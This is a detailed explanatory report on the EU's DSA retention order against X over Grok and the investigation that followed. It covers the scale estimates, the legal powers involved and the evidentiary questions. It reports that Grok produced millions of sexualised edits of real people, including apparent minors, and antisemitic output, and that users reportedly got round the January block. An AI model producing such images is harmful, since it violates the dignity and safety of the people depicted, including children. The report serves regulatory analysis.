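# The European Commission's January 2026 order that X keep its Grok documents

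## The Grok images and the rules that applied to X

On 8 January 2026 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, said it had ordered the social media platform X to keep all internal documents and data about its AI chatbot, Grok, until the end of the year. Users had been using Grok to make sexualised versions of photographs of real people, including children, and the Commission had not yet opened an investigation, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* (2026).

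### X, Grok and the companies behind them

Elon Musk bought X, then called Twitter, in October 2022. A Dublin company, X Internet Unlimited Company, runs it in the EU. The European Commission's register of supervised platforms lists about 115 million monthly EU users for X, based on X's own count. Musk's AI start-up, xAI, makes Grok. Since March 2025, X and xAI have had the same parent company, X.AI Holdings Corp., which Musk controls.

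This corporate structure had already caused a dispute. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation on the duties of online platforms, places those duties on the "provider" of a service but does not define the word. X argued that the Dublin company alone was the provider, because the European Commission had addressed its original designation of the platform only to that company and because only the firm that runs a service can carry out the duties. The Commission rejected this argument in *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). It interpreted "provider" as the whole economic unit behind a service, including parent companies and a controlling shareholder, because a subsidiary that follows its parent's instructions cannot secure compliance by itself. Its evidence of Musk's control included his own posts announcing changes to the platform. The Commission therefore addressed the decision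 to the Dublin company, X Holdings Corp., X.AI Holdings Corp. and Musk personally. On this interpretation, it could later describe Grok as a tool "developed by the provider of X" in a press release of 26 January 2026, reprinted by IT-Online, although xAI and the Dublin company are separate firms.

X began building Grok into the platform in 2024. Users can have it generate text and images, or add background information to other people's posts. They can also send questions and requests to Grok's public account on X, which posts its answers, including any images, where others can see them. In Grok's separate app and website, people can generate images in private.

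### The image edits of December 2025 and January 2026

X released a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* and South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and a surge of requests from users followed, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Many users asked Grok's account to remove the clothes of women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. Some of the women were well-known performers, and others appeared to be ordinary users. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January,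 compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

On 8 January (some outlets say 9 January), X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users, and the number of images dropped sharply. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. Neither change covered the separate Grok app and website.

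The most widely reported count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. Musk had sued the group in 2023 over its earlier research on X; a court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The group drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised and 101 (0.5%) as sexualised images of people who were probably children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying those shares to the full total gave an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

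These numbers look more precise than they are. The figure for children is based on only 101 images, so its sampling error is about a fifth either way, and a range of 19,000 to 28,000 would be fairer. The sampling error on the 3 million is only about 1%, but there is doubt about what the group counted. Its definition, quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, includes photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or with sexual fluids, but also of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary beach photograph could qualify. An AI tool did at least part of the sorting. A spokesperson for the group told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed", but it is unclear how much people checked by hand.

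The group also did not look at the users' prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether Grok had edited a real picture or invented one, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the person in it had agreed. The 3 million figure is therefore not a count of non-consensual images, though press reports often treated it as one. "Appearing to show children" describes how old the people look. The group did not try to determine whether any particular picture was legally child sexual abuse material, and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing such material. Of the images of children in the sample, 29% were still accessible on X on 15 January.

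Two other counts suggest that at least the scale is about right. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to classify images as sexual or not, and then checked a selection by eye. They put the share of sexualised images of women at 41% or more, which comes to 1.8 million over nine days. They left out men and children, which accounts for some of the gap with the larger estimate. On 5 January, the research group AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of more than 20,000 images. The group found people in minimal attire in 53% of them, and 81% of those people presented as women. That is roughly 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's figure. All three counts are worldwide, but the Commission's powers cover only X's service in the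 EU.

### What the Digital Services Act asks of a platform like X

The DSA dates from October 2022 and covers services that connect people with content, goods or other services, such as social networks and online marketplaces. Its strictest rules apply to very large online platforms, which are platforms the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission supervises these platforms itself. Each member state also has a national authority for the DSA, called a Digital Services Coordinator. X's coordinator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because X has its EU base there. The Commission designated X in April 2023, and the strictest rules have applied to it since 28 August 2023.

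The rules that matter most for Grok are the duties on systemic risk. A systemic risk is a danger that arises from how a very large platform works or how people use it. The DSA's list includes the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights and the rights of the child, gender-based violence, and serious damage to people's physical or mental well-being. The platform must check its service for these risks at least once a year and take reasonable measures against them. It must also make an ad hoc risk assessment before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation that covers, among other questions, whether X made such an assessment for Grok.

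These duties concern the platform's precautions. One unlawful picture on X does not put X in breach of them, and removing it afterwards does not make up for a missing assessment. Grok fits this scheme a little awkwardly. In *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics pointed out that the DSA governs platforms that host what users post, while another EU law, the AI Act, treats AI systems as products and regulates them before release. Grok produces content and also appears on a platform that hosts it. The Commission can apply the DSA's systemic-risk duties because putting Grok inside X was a choice about the design of a very large platform. The duties cover that choice regardless of who or what makes the pictures.

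Enforcement usually follows the steps below. The dates are from X's first case and come from the European Commission's December 2025 decision.

| Step | What happens | X's first case |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The Commission puts questions to the platform or demands documents. It needs no open investigation to do this. | 12 October 2023, with five more by June 2025 |
| Formal proceedings | The Commission opens an investigation into suspected infringements, without prejudging the result. National authorities lose their power to act on the same suspicions. | 18 December 2023 |
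| Preliminary findings | The Commission sets out the infringements it provisionally sees. The platform can consult the file and reply. | 12 July 2024; X replied on 26 September |
| Non-compliance decision | After consulting a board of the national coordinators, the Commission finds a breach. It can fine the provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. | 5 December 2025 |

During formal proceedings, the Commission can accept binding commitments from the platform. It can also impose interim measures, which are temporary obligations to prevent serious harm before it reaches a decision. After a decision, it can add penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the provider fails to comply.

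The reply stage can take a long time. X's outside advisers spent five days reading the file in a Commission data room in August 2024, asked for more documents, and obtained two deadline extensions. The decision came nearly 17 months after the preliminary findings.

### The Commission's record with X before January 2026

One part of the December 2023 proceedings concerned illegal content: how X handled users' reports of it, what X did to limit its spread, and what risks came from the recommender systems, the software that selects which posts people see. The other part concerned deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. On 14 March 2024 the Commission sent X a request for information about the risks of spreading AI-generated content, and X answered that April. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to keep documents about its recommender systems.

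Only the part on design, advertising and data had reached a decision by the time of the Grok images. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, for three infringements:

- €45 million for the blue "verified" checkmark. Twitter had used it to confirm who was behind an account, and X sold it to subscribers, which in the Commission's view deceived users about which accounts were authentic.
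- €35 million for the public archive of advertisements that every very large platform must keep. The Commission found X's neither properly searchable nor reliable.
- €40 million for failing to give qualified researchers access to publicly available data without undue delay.

The Commission held that all three infringements had lasted at least 27 months and were continuing. It counted the novelty of the law in X's favour and found no aggravating circumstances. It is hard to say how close the fine came to the legal maximum, because the 6% ceiling applies to each infringement separately and the Commission measured it against the turnover of the whole economic unit under Musk's control, a figure that X had declined to supply. The Commission concluded that even the three fines together were below 6% of the turnover of X Holdings Corp. alone. In February 2026, X.AI Holdings asked the EU's General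 Court to annul the decision (EUR-Lex, *Action brought on 16 February 2026*, 2026).

None of the fine was for illegal content or Grok. When the image edits began, the Commission was still working on the illegal-content part of the case, which it had opened two years earlier.

The Commission had, however, asked X about Grok. In mid-2025 the chatbot's account posted antisemitic content, and the Commission responded with a request for information. The Brussels Times dates the request to November 2025, but the Commission's press release of 26 January 2026 gives 19 September. The Commission sent the request, so its date should stand, although its online register of enforcement steps omits the request. The November date probably belongs to a second exchange, which reports may have merged with the first. *EU looking into X's AI chatbot over 'appalling' Holocaust denial reports* (Newman, 2025), published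 on 20 November, reported that the Commission had contacted X about Grok output that allegedly denied the use of gas for mass murder in the Holocaust. The date of X's answers is less certain. They arrived in December according to The Brussels Times, but in the same week as the January order according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*.

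## What the order required and how a retention order works

### The announcements of 5 and 8 January

The Commission first condemned the images on Monday 5 January 2026. At its midday press briefing, technology spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission was looking into the matter "very seriously" and called the output illegal, appalling and disgusting, The Record reported. He was referring to Grok's "spicy mode", a setting for sexually explicit content that dates from the summer of 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission requires X to keep all data on its artificial intelligence*. The photo-editing feature came later, on 29 December, but officials and reporters often treated the two as the same thing.

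Regnier announced the retention order on Thursday 8 January. Space Daily quoted him as saying that X had to keep "all internal documents and data relating to Grok" until the end of 2026. According to a Reuters report on GDN Online, he explained that "we have doubts about your compliance" and that the Commission needed to be able to see the documents if it explicitly asked for them. He added that the Commission had not opened a new formal investigation. The Brussels Times wrote that there was no investigation yet, which was true of Grok but not of X, because the illegal-content part of the December 2023 case against X was still running.

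The Commission announced the order on 8 January, which many reports treat as the date of the order itself. But Regnier spoke of an order already made, and Agence Europe wrote that the Commission "confirmed" it that day. No public account gives the date the Commission adopted the order or the date X received it. The surge of images began only on 31 December, so the first week of January is the most likely time, though 8 January is possible. The exact date could matter because X would presumably not have breached the order by deleting something before receiving it.

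The Commission does not appear to have published the order's text. The DSA requires it to publish decisions on interim measures, binding commitments, non-compliance, fines and daily penalties, but not monitoring measures such as this one. More surprisingly, the Commission's online list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, omits the order. X's entry shows nothing between the fine of December 2025 and the investigation of 26 January 2026. The list does include two earlier retention orders, one to X and one to TikTok, each with a press release. The omission is most likely clerical, because the Grok order seems to have had no press release of its own.

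The European Commission also announced the order in a social media post, so there is no real doubt that it exists. The post describes the material slightly differently, as documents and data "concerning Grok's features". An email about how many people worked on Grok's safety would relate to Grok, but a lawyer could argue that it did not concern a feature. Without the order's text, outsiders cannot tell which wording X has to follow.

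### The power to make a platform keep documents

The legal basis is almost certainly Article 72 of the DSA, the only article on the Commission's enforcement powers under the regulation that mentions keeping documents. In the text the Council of the EU (2022) published, it lets the Commission take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether very large online platforms comply. The Commission can demand access to their databases and algorithms, ask for explanations of them, and appoint outside experts and auditors. It can also order a provider to keep "all documents deemed to be necessary" to assess compliance.

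The article does not require an open investigation, or even a suspicion of a particular breach, so the Commission could order X to keep its Grok documents before opening formal proceedings on 26 January. The article also sets no maximum period. The main limit is that the order must be necessary, and the Commission is the first to judge whether it is. An order to keep every internal document about a product for about a year is a broad use of the power. The Commission's best argument for such a broad order is that in early January it could not yet know which documents would matter.

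Article 72 also does not list what a retention order must state. When the Commission demands information by a formal decision, by contrast, the DSA requires it to state the legal basis, the purpose, the possible penalties and the right to go to court.

### What disobeying the order could cost

The Commission can fine a provider up to 1% of its total annual income or worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year if the provider intentionally or negligently disobeys a measure under Article 72. The maximum fine for breaching the DSA's main duties is 6%.

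Take an invented platform with a worldwide turnover of €5 billion:

- For breaching the retention order, the fine could reach 1%, or €50 million.
- For breaching a main duty, such as the duty to assess systemic risks, it could reach 6%, or €300 million.

These are ceilings, and actual fines can be far lower. The gap between them could still tempt the platform's managers to lose files they believed would prove a €300 million infringement, but the smaller fine would not replace the larger one. The Commission could punish the loss of the documents and still prove the main infringement by other means, for a total of up to €350 million in this example.

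The Commission needs the documents more for some charges than for others. A platform has to send the Commission its ad hoc risk assessment before the launch, so the Commission already knows whether it received one. Internal messages matter more for showing what managers knew and when. That bears on the fine, because the Commission can impose one only if the infringement was intentional or negligent.

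The Commission also lacks its usual means of applying pressure day by day. Article 76 allows penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company answer a formal demand for information, submit to an inspection, or obey interim measures, binding commitments or a non-compliance decision. Retention orders are not on that list. For the invented platform, such payments could reach about €685,000 a day and would pass the €50 million ceiling after 73 days. (The 73 days are the same for any turnover.)

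Excluding retention orders from enforcement by daily payments makes some sense, because payments cannot restore a deleted file. But payments would be useful against a company that openly refused to switch off a deletion programme. In that case the Commission would do better to demand the documents themselves by formal decision, which it can enforce with daily payments.

Before imposing even the 1% fine, the Commission must send the company preliminary findings and give it at least 14 days to reply. It normally has five years to impose the fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. Investigative steps such as a request for information restart the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time during which a court case is pending.

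### The earlier orders to TikTok and X

Retention orders are rare, at least among the measures the Commission makes public. Its enforcement list shows only two across all the platforms it supervises.

TikTok received the first retention order on 5 December 2024, during Romania's presidential election. The Commission had received information about the election, including declassified material pointing to Russian interference. It ordered TikTok to preserve data on risks its service could pose to elections and civic discourse in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2025). Newman (2024) reported in *TikTok faces EU data retention order after questions on role* that the order also covered internal documents on the design and functioning of TikTok's recommender systems. The order concerned national elections between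 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025, but those dates do not show how long TikTok had to keep the data. The European Commission (2024) said at the time that it had no position on whether TikTok had broken the law. It opened formal proceedings 12 days later.

The order to X followed on 17 January 2025, and in this case an investigation was already open. The Commission combined it with a demand that X hand over internal documentation on its recommender system, and any recent changes to it, by 15 February. The retention order required X to preserve documents on changes to the design and functioning of its recommender algorithms between 17 January and 31 December 2025, unless the investigation ended sooner. The Commission also asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs, the interfaces through which outside software can read content on the platform, according to EU Reporter's *Commission addresses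 additional investigatory measures to X in the ongoing proceedings*.

The Grok order covers a much wider subject than the 2025 order, which protected records of changes to recommender algorithms. Documents about the photo-editing feature would have fallen under the 2025 order only if they also concerned those algorithms, whereas the 2026 order covers Grok as a whole. Its reported wording has no starting date, so it appears to include documents that already existed as well as those X has produced since. The end date is the same for all of them, so the order requires X to keep a memo from January 2026 for nearly a year but one from late November for only about five weeks.

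Regnier called the new order an extension of the one from 2025, but he probably meant that the Commission had issued a separate order applying the same power to another part of X. Under its published terms, the earlier order had ended on 31 December, eight days before he spoke. CADE describes the 2025 order only as a similar one, and the Commission's social media post mentions only Grok, which fits this reading. The Commission could instead have prolonged the earlier order before it expired, but then the surge of Grok images could hardly have been the reason. It could also have revived the old duty on recommender algorithms and added Grok to it.

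If the 2026 order covers only Grok, X's duty to preserve new records about its recommender algorithms may have lapsed at the end of 2025, while the Commission was still investigating them. There may also have been a gap in X's duty to preserve records in the first days of January, when users were making the images in great numbers. The Grok order would cover records from those days only if X had not already deleted them when the order arrived.

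### What the order did not require

The order required X to keep its Grok documents, but not to hand them over, change how Grok worked or remove images. X restricted Grok's image generation that month, but the order did not require this. The Commission has other powers to obtain evidence and to change a service, which differ from retention orders in whom they bind and how the Commission can enforce them. The comparison below follows the DSA's text.

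| Measure | What the recipient must do | Whom the Commission can address | Maximum penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention order | Keep the specified documents | The platform's provider | Fine of 1% of turnover |
| Request for information | Answer questions or supply documents by a deadline | The provider, and other businesses or professionals who may know about the suspected infringement | Fine of 1%; daily payments if the request is a formal decision |
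| Inspection | Let officials enter, examine and copy records, and question staff | The provider and the same outside parties | Fine of 1%; daily payments if the inspection is by formal decision |
| Interim measures | Obey temporary obligations, which can include changes to the service | The provider | Fine of 6%; daily payments |

A company must answer a Commission request for information only if the request is made by formal decision. If the request is "simple", the company can be fined for a false or misleading answer but not for failing to answer. In its social media post, the Commission said it was reviewing X's answers to the request about Grok that it had sent in 2025, and that it had ordered X to keep documents.

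Inspections are the most intrusive way to gather evidence. Officials can demand explanations of a company's algorithms and seal its premises and records for as long as the inspection requires. If the company resists, the member state must help, with police if necessary. The Commission can therefore physically secure documents during an inspection, whereas under a retention order it relies on the company to keep them.

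Of the four, only interim measures could have restricted Grok directly. The Commission can order them only in proceedings that may lead to a non-compliance decision, and only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users and it finds that there appears to be an infringement. A retention order has none of these requirements, so the Commission can issue one quickly.

A retention order is useful because it keeps documents available for the Commission to request later. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* explained that the Commission could use later requests for information to demand the data TikTok had been ordered to retain. Retention gives officials time to work out what to ask for, but until they ask, they may have little idea whether the company is complying.

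### How preservation can fail

The following cases illustrate how a retention order can go wrong. They are not allegations that X or xAI lost or destroyed anything.

Automatic deletion is the simplest problem. Suppose a company erases its server logs after seven days and its staff's chat messages after 30. If an order arrives on 8 January, the logs from 31 December are already gone, and messages from early December are being deleted each day. The company has to find and turn off every automatic deletion setting, including those on former employees' accounts and on services it rents from other firms. An engineer who misses one may accidentally destroy evidence, and the company could still be fined if that amounted to negligence.

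There is also disagreement over scope. It is unclear whether documents "relating to Grok" include records of how X's recommender system spread Grok's pictures, or tests of an AI model that the company later used in Grok's separate app. Suzanne Vergnolle, who has studied X's risk reports under the DSA, found that none of the three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok comes in three variants and is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so the reports should have covered it. A company that took the opposite view could in good faith keep too few documents under a retention order, and the Commission might discover this only when it asked for one that no longer existed.

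A further difficulty is that Article 72 binds only the provider of the platform. If the records of Grok's training and safety tests sit on xAI's servers, xAI could go on deleting them as usual even while the Dublin company that runs X keeps everything it has. On the Commission's broad interpretation of "provider", the duty could reach the whole group. But X.AI Holdings has challenged the December 2025 decision at the EU's General Court and asks, as a fallback, for the annulment of at least the part addressed to it, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026). If the court interprets "provider" more narrowly, that could weaken the Commission's position on retention too. The Commission could avoid much of the problem by sending xAI a request for information before xAI deletes the records, since those requests can go to businesses other than the provider.

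A retention order cannot preserve a document that nobody wrote. If a platform launched a feature without assessing its risks, it would have no assessment to keep. In a case about missing precautions, the lack of an assessment could itself be evidence, provided the Commission can be confident that none was deleted.

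## From keeping documents to a formal investigation

The Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok on 26 January 2026, 18 days after it announced the retention order. By then X had restricted Grok's image editing twice.

### X's restrictions in January

X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying users on 8 or 9 January, but subscribers could still ask Grok to undress people. According to a Futurism timeline that draws on reporting by Wired, Grok's website also kept producing graphic sexual images for free, some of apparent children.

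X's safety team announced the stricter rule on 14 January, writing that it had "implemented technological measures to prevent the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, DW reported. X also announced a geoblock, which restricts the generation of certain images based on the user's location. Making any image through the Grok account remained a paid feature, according to TechSpot.

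Gizmodo noted that the statement set different rules for the public Grok account and the Grok tab inside X, so it is safest to read the promise about photographs as covering only the account. According to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, X made the changes after authorities in the United Kingdom and California had opened investigations, so the Commission was only one source of pressure.

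The Commission did not mention either restriction in its press release of 26 January, which IT-Online reprinted. It warned that it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service". This suggests that officials did not yet consider the January changes sufficient, although they may simply have wanted to keep the option open.

### What later tests found

On 15 January The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the block was not yet working for Grok inside X, and TechSpot mentioned reports that users could easily get round it. These accounts date from the block's first days, so they may describe a slow rollout rather than a lasting failure.

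In early February, Reuters reported that users could still make Grok generate deepfake nudes, according to Social Media Today. It is unclear whether this concerned Grok on X, the separate app or both. NBC published a similar report in April. X's safety team responded that it prohibits users from generating non-consensual explicit deepfakes and from using its tools "to undress real people", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. This response doesn't show how reliably X's software enforces those rules.

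In June, Wired investigated Grok.com. Its reporters reviewed hundreds of public links to material from Grok Imagine, the image and video generator, and found dozens that led to sexualised images and videos, some made without the subject's consent. The material included simulated sexual acts, scenes of coercion and full nudity, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The women shown included celebrities and the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. IBTimes UK reported that the material disappeared from Grok.com after Wired asked about it, and that X removed matching links from its own platform for breaking its rules.

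Social Media Today took this as proof that Grok was still generating deepfake nudes. It may well have been, but finding an image on a website in June does not show when it was made. Wired's review of those links also did not test the January block on X's Grok account. The links on X matter most to the Commission's case because they led X's users to the material.

### The charges and the articles cited

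The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out three charges in the new proceedings. The Commission suspects that X failed to assess the systemic risks of deploying Grok in the EU, failed to mitigate them, and failed to carry out and send an ad hoc risk assessment before launching Grok's features on X.

The press release cites four provisions of the DSA. Three of them match the charges, based on the regulation's text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022).

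| Provision cited | What the platform must do | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 34(1) | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them | Yes, for the failure to assess risks and the missing ad hoc assessment |
| Article 34(2) | Consider how factors such as recommender systems, content moderation and the enforcement of its terms affect those risks | Yes, for the failure to assess risks |
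| Article 35(1) | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks | Yes, for the failure to mitigate them |
| Article 42(2) | Publish details of its content moderators, their qualifications and languages, and indicators of accuracy | No |

The Commission probably meant Article 42(4), which requires platforms to send it the results of their risk assessments, since none of the charges concern how many moderators X employs or which languages they speak. When the Commission opened its first case against X in 2023, it cited Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1) but not Article 42, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. So the new citation seems to belong to the new charge about sending an assessment.

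The decision that opened the proceedings might settle the point, but the European Commission's enforcement list links only to a press release for this case. The slip need not damage the case, because the Commission can correct it in its preliminary findings. It must do so by then if it wants to rely on Article 42(4), since it can base a final decision only on objections that X has had a chance to answer.

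The press release is also less precise about timing than the regulation. X had to *carry out* an ad hoc risk assessment before launch, but Article 42(4) requires it to *send* the results "without undue delay upon completion". A platform that finished its assessment the evening before a launch could lawfully send the results shortly after the launch.

### Proving that X failed to assess the risks

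The millions of sexualised images cannot prove the case alone, because X's duties concern how it handled risk. According to MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok*, the question is whether the risks were foreseeable and whether X adequately assessed and mitigated them before large-scale deployment. Non-consensual pornography was already a well-known danger of image generators, so the Commission should find foreseeability easier to prove than inadequate assessment or mitigation.

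The Commission must then show that X did not "diligently" identify and analyse the danger. A risk assessment has to be specific to the service, reflect how severe and likely each risk is, and consider deliberate misuse and the rapid spread of illegal content. A general statement that AI tools can be misused would hardly be enough for a feature that let users alter a stranger's photograph and posted the result in public.

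The European Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements gives an idea of the standard. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the Commission criticised Meta for not sufficiently assessing particular tactics that scammers used repeatedly, or the severity and probability of the risk. The equivalent for Grok would be evidence that X never examined requests to put real women in bikinis, although it had reason to expect them.

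The most useful records would be draft risk assessments, safety test results and warnings from staff. The DSA also requires an independent compliance function, whose head can take concerns directly to the company's management body. That body must review the platform's risk strategies at least once a year. Minutes of those reviews could show whether anyone raised Grok and what managers decided.

X already had to keep some of this material before the retention order. Under Article 34(3), a platform must preserve the supporting documents of its risk assessments for at least three years and hand them over on request. But if X never assessed a Grok feature, it may have no supporting documents to preserve. The retention order covers product plans, engineers' messages and anything else related to Grok, whether or not X used it in an assessment.

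Auditors may also hold relevant evidence, and the Commission can request information from them directly. Very large online platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit, and X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on X's compliance with Articles 34 and 35. X then changed auditor, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). FTI's audit predates the photo-editing feature, so it cannot show that X mishandled the feature, but it could help show that X knew of weaknesses in its risk management.

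### Proving that X failed to reduce them

Article 35 requires a platform to take measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective for the risks involved. Its examples include changing a feature's design, testing algorithms, improving moderation and protecting children. It does not require a platform to prevent every harmful image, so the Commission must show that X's measures fell short of the Article 35 standard.

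The January restrictions could help either side. X could present them as a quick response to an unexpected form of abuse. The Commission could reply that X restricted the feature about two weeks after launching it, so the same restriction could have been in place at launch. Records of earlier proposals would help decide between these accounts. If engineers had suggested blocking edits of real people before launch and managers refused, X could hardly say it had not thought of the measure.

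Other useful records include filter tests, users' complaints, X's response times and staffing decisions. Vergnolle, citing reporting on internal documents, says Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Investigators would need to interpret that number carefully, because X's own moderators may have handled some of the same risks. Staff lists and job descriptions could clarify who was responsible.

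X is likely to argue that its safeguards are proportionate. In its third yearly risk report, X (2025) described them as proportional to its capacity and intended to avoid unnecessary restrictions, with special consideration for freedom of expression. Article 35 requires platforms to consider fundamental rights when they choose measures. The argument has some force for satire and political images, but much less for altering a photograph to undress a private person.

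Article 35 also ties mitigation measures to the risks a platform has "identified" under Article 34. A court seems unlikely to accept an argument that X had no duty to mitigate a risk it had not identified, because that would reward platforms for not looking for risks.

### Proving that X skipped the ad hoc assessment

The Commission already knows whether it received an ad hoc risk assessment from X. Proving that X needed one is harder, because the duty applies only to features "likely to have a critical impact" on a platform's risks, and the regulation does not define "critical".

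X could say that photo editing was a modest addition to its existing image generator, while the Commission could point to the surge in Grok's images that Conger and colleagues measured. But X had to judge the feature's likely impact before the launch, without knowing those numbers. Forecasts of how many people would use the feature, or an internal memo on whether it needed an assessment, would therefore be better evidence than the surge.

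The Commission refers to Grok's "functionalities" in the plural, and X has added them in stages since 2024. The Commission may have to decide for each one whether its impact was likely to be critical, so it needs the release date of each, including any separate dates for EU countries.

The dates of documents matter. Suppose, for example, that an engineer tested the editing tool and found that it undressed people in 30 of 100 photographs on request. A report of this dated 20 December would suggest that X knew of the danger when it launched the feature on 29 December. A report dated 5 January would show only what X learned after the launch. It would still matter for mitigation, because X would then have had to act on it.

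### The extension to X's recommender system

On the same day, the Commission extended its December 2023 case to X's recently announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system. The Commission's enforcement list puts both steps under one entry, but they concern different uses of Grok. The new proceedings cover Grok's features on X, such as making and editing images, while the extension covers how X selects posts for its users, including posts made entirely by humans.

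If a Grok-based recommender promoted sexualised pictures because they attracted attention, it would increase the harm from the image generator. MediaLaws therefore treats amplification as part of the same structural problem. But the Commission could prove a failure in either system without proving one in the other. To prove a failure in the recommender, it would need records of what the system rewards, comparisons between the old and new versions, and any tests of whether the switch spread more illegal content.

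The Grok retention order probably covers documents about X's switch to a recommender based on Grok. It may not cover records of the older recommender, which matter for comparing the two, and the 2025 order on recommender records had expired.

### Whether X's risk duties cover Grok

All three charges about Grok depend on the scope of Article 34, which requires a platform to assess risks from its "service and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", or from how people use the service. In Vergnolle's view, Grok falls within this scope because of its legal and technical links to X.

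She criticised X's three yearly risk reports for omitting Grok and for their treatment of child sexual abuse material. One report called it a "highly adversarial area" but classed its dissemination as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. In her view, X understood the protection of minors too narrowly, concentrating on users' ages and children's access to the platform. This would leave out a child who has never used X but whose photograph someone else uploads.

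All three reports omit Grok, but the omission is hardest to explain in the third, which covers July 2024 to June 2025. By then, X had offered Grok's features for many months. The second report dates from August 2024. The first, X's *TIUC DSA SRA Report 2023* (2023), predates Grok's integration into the platform, so its omission means little. None of the three could have assessed the photo-editing feature of December 2025, for which the missing document would be an ad hoc assessment.

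X heavily redacted the public version of its 2025 report, according to Kogon in *DSA News*. The DSA lets platforms remove confidential information from the reports they publish, provided they send the complete versions to the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator. If Vergnolle worked from the public versions, a redacted passage could still mention Grok. The Commission can easily check this in the complete reports.

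X does not appear to have explained publicly why its reports leave Grok out. The best argument for leaving it out starts from Article 2(2), which excludes services that are not "intermediary services", even if companies provide them through one. An intermediary service such as hosting stores information that users supply. Because Grok produces new information, X could call it a separate xAI product available on X. It could add that the Commission can designate a chatbot in its own right, as it did with ChatGPT in August 2026, but has not designated Grok.

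This argument is fairly strong for Grok.com and the separate app but weak for Grok inside X. Even if Grok were treated as a separate product, X would still be responsible for adding it to the platform, giving it a public account and showing its pictures to other users. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It notes that the DSA has no definition limiting what counts as a "related system", and that recital 118 of the AI Act places AI models embedded in very large platforms under the DSA's risk rules. A recital only helps to interpret a law, but this one covers almost exactly this situation.

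The Commission has limited its charges to Grok's functionalities "in the X service", where its case is stronger. Wired's findings about Grok.com therefore fall largely outside those charges, except where links or posts brought the material onto X.

### What opening proceedings changed

The Commission gained few new ways to collect evidence, because Article 65 had already allowed it to use its investigative powers without opening a case. The Commission said it would continue with requests for information, interviews or inspections, though it can interview only people who consent.

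The bigger change was that, once it opened proceedings, the Commission could use the evidence to work towards a non-compliance decision and consider interim measures. Interim measures require urgency, which X's January restrictions made harder to show, at least for the Grok account. Proof that the block on X still failed would make urgency easier to show.

X could also offer commitments. If the Commission found them sufficient, it could make them binding and declare that it had no further grounds for action. It could reopen the case if X broke them, if the facts changed materially, or if its decision had relied on incomplete or misleading information. The preserved records might show, for example, that X had given a false account of how Grok worked.

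National authorities lost their DSA powers over the same suspected infringements. This changed little in practice because the Commission alone enforces the systemic-risk duties against very large online platforms, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains. Digital Services Coordinators must send the Commission what they know about the suspected infringements. The Commission also involved Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán in the investigation, which can use its own investigative powers in Ireland at the Commission's request.

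People affected by the images can still complain to the coordinator in their own country. The transfer of power does not extend to other laws. For example, Ireland's Data Protection Commission can investigate Grok's use of personal data, and French prosecutors can pursue possible crimes. However, national courts should avoid DSA rulings that could conflict with the decision the Commission is considering.

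## How far the case had got by December 2026

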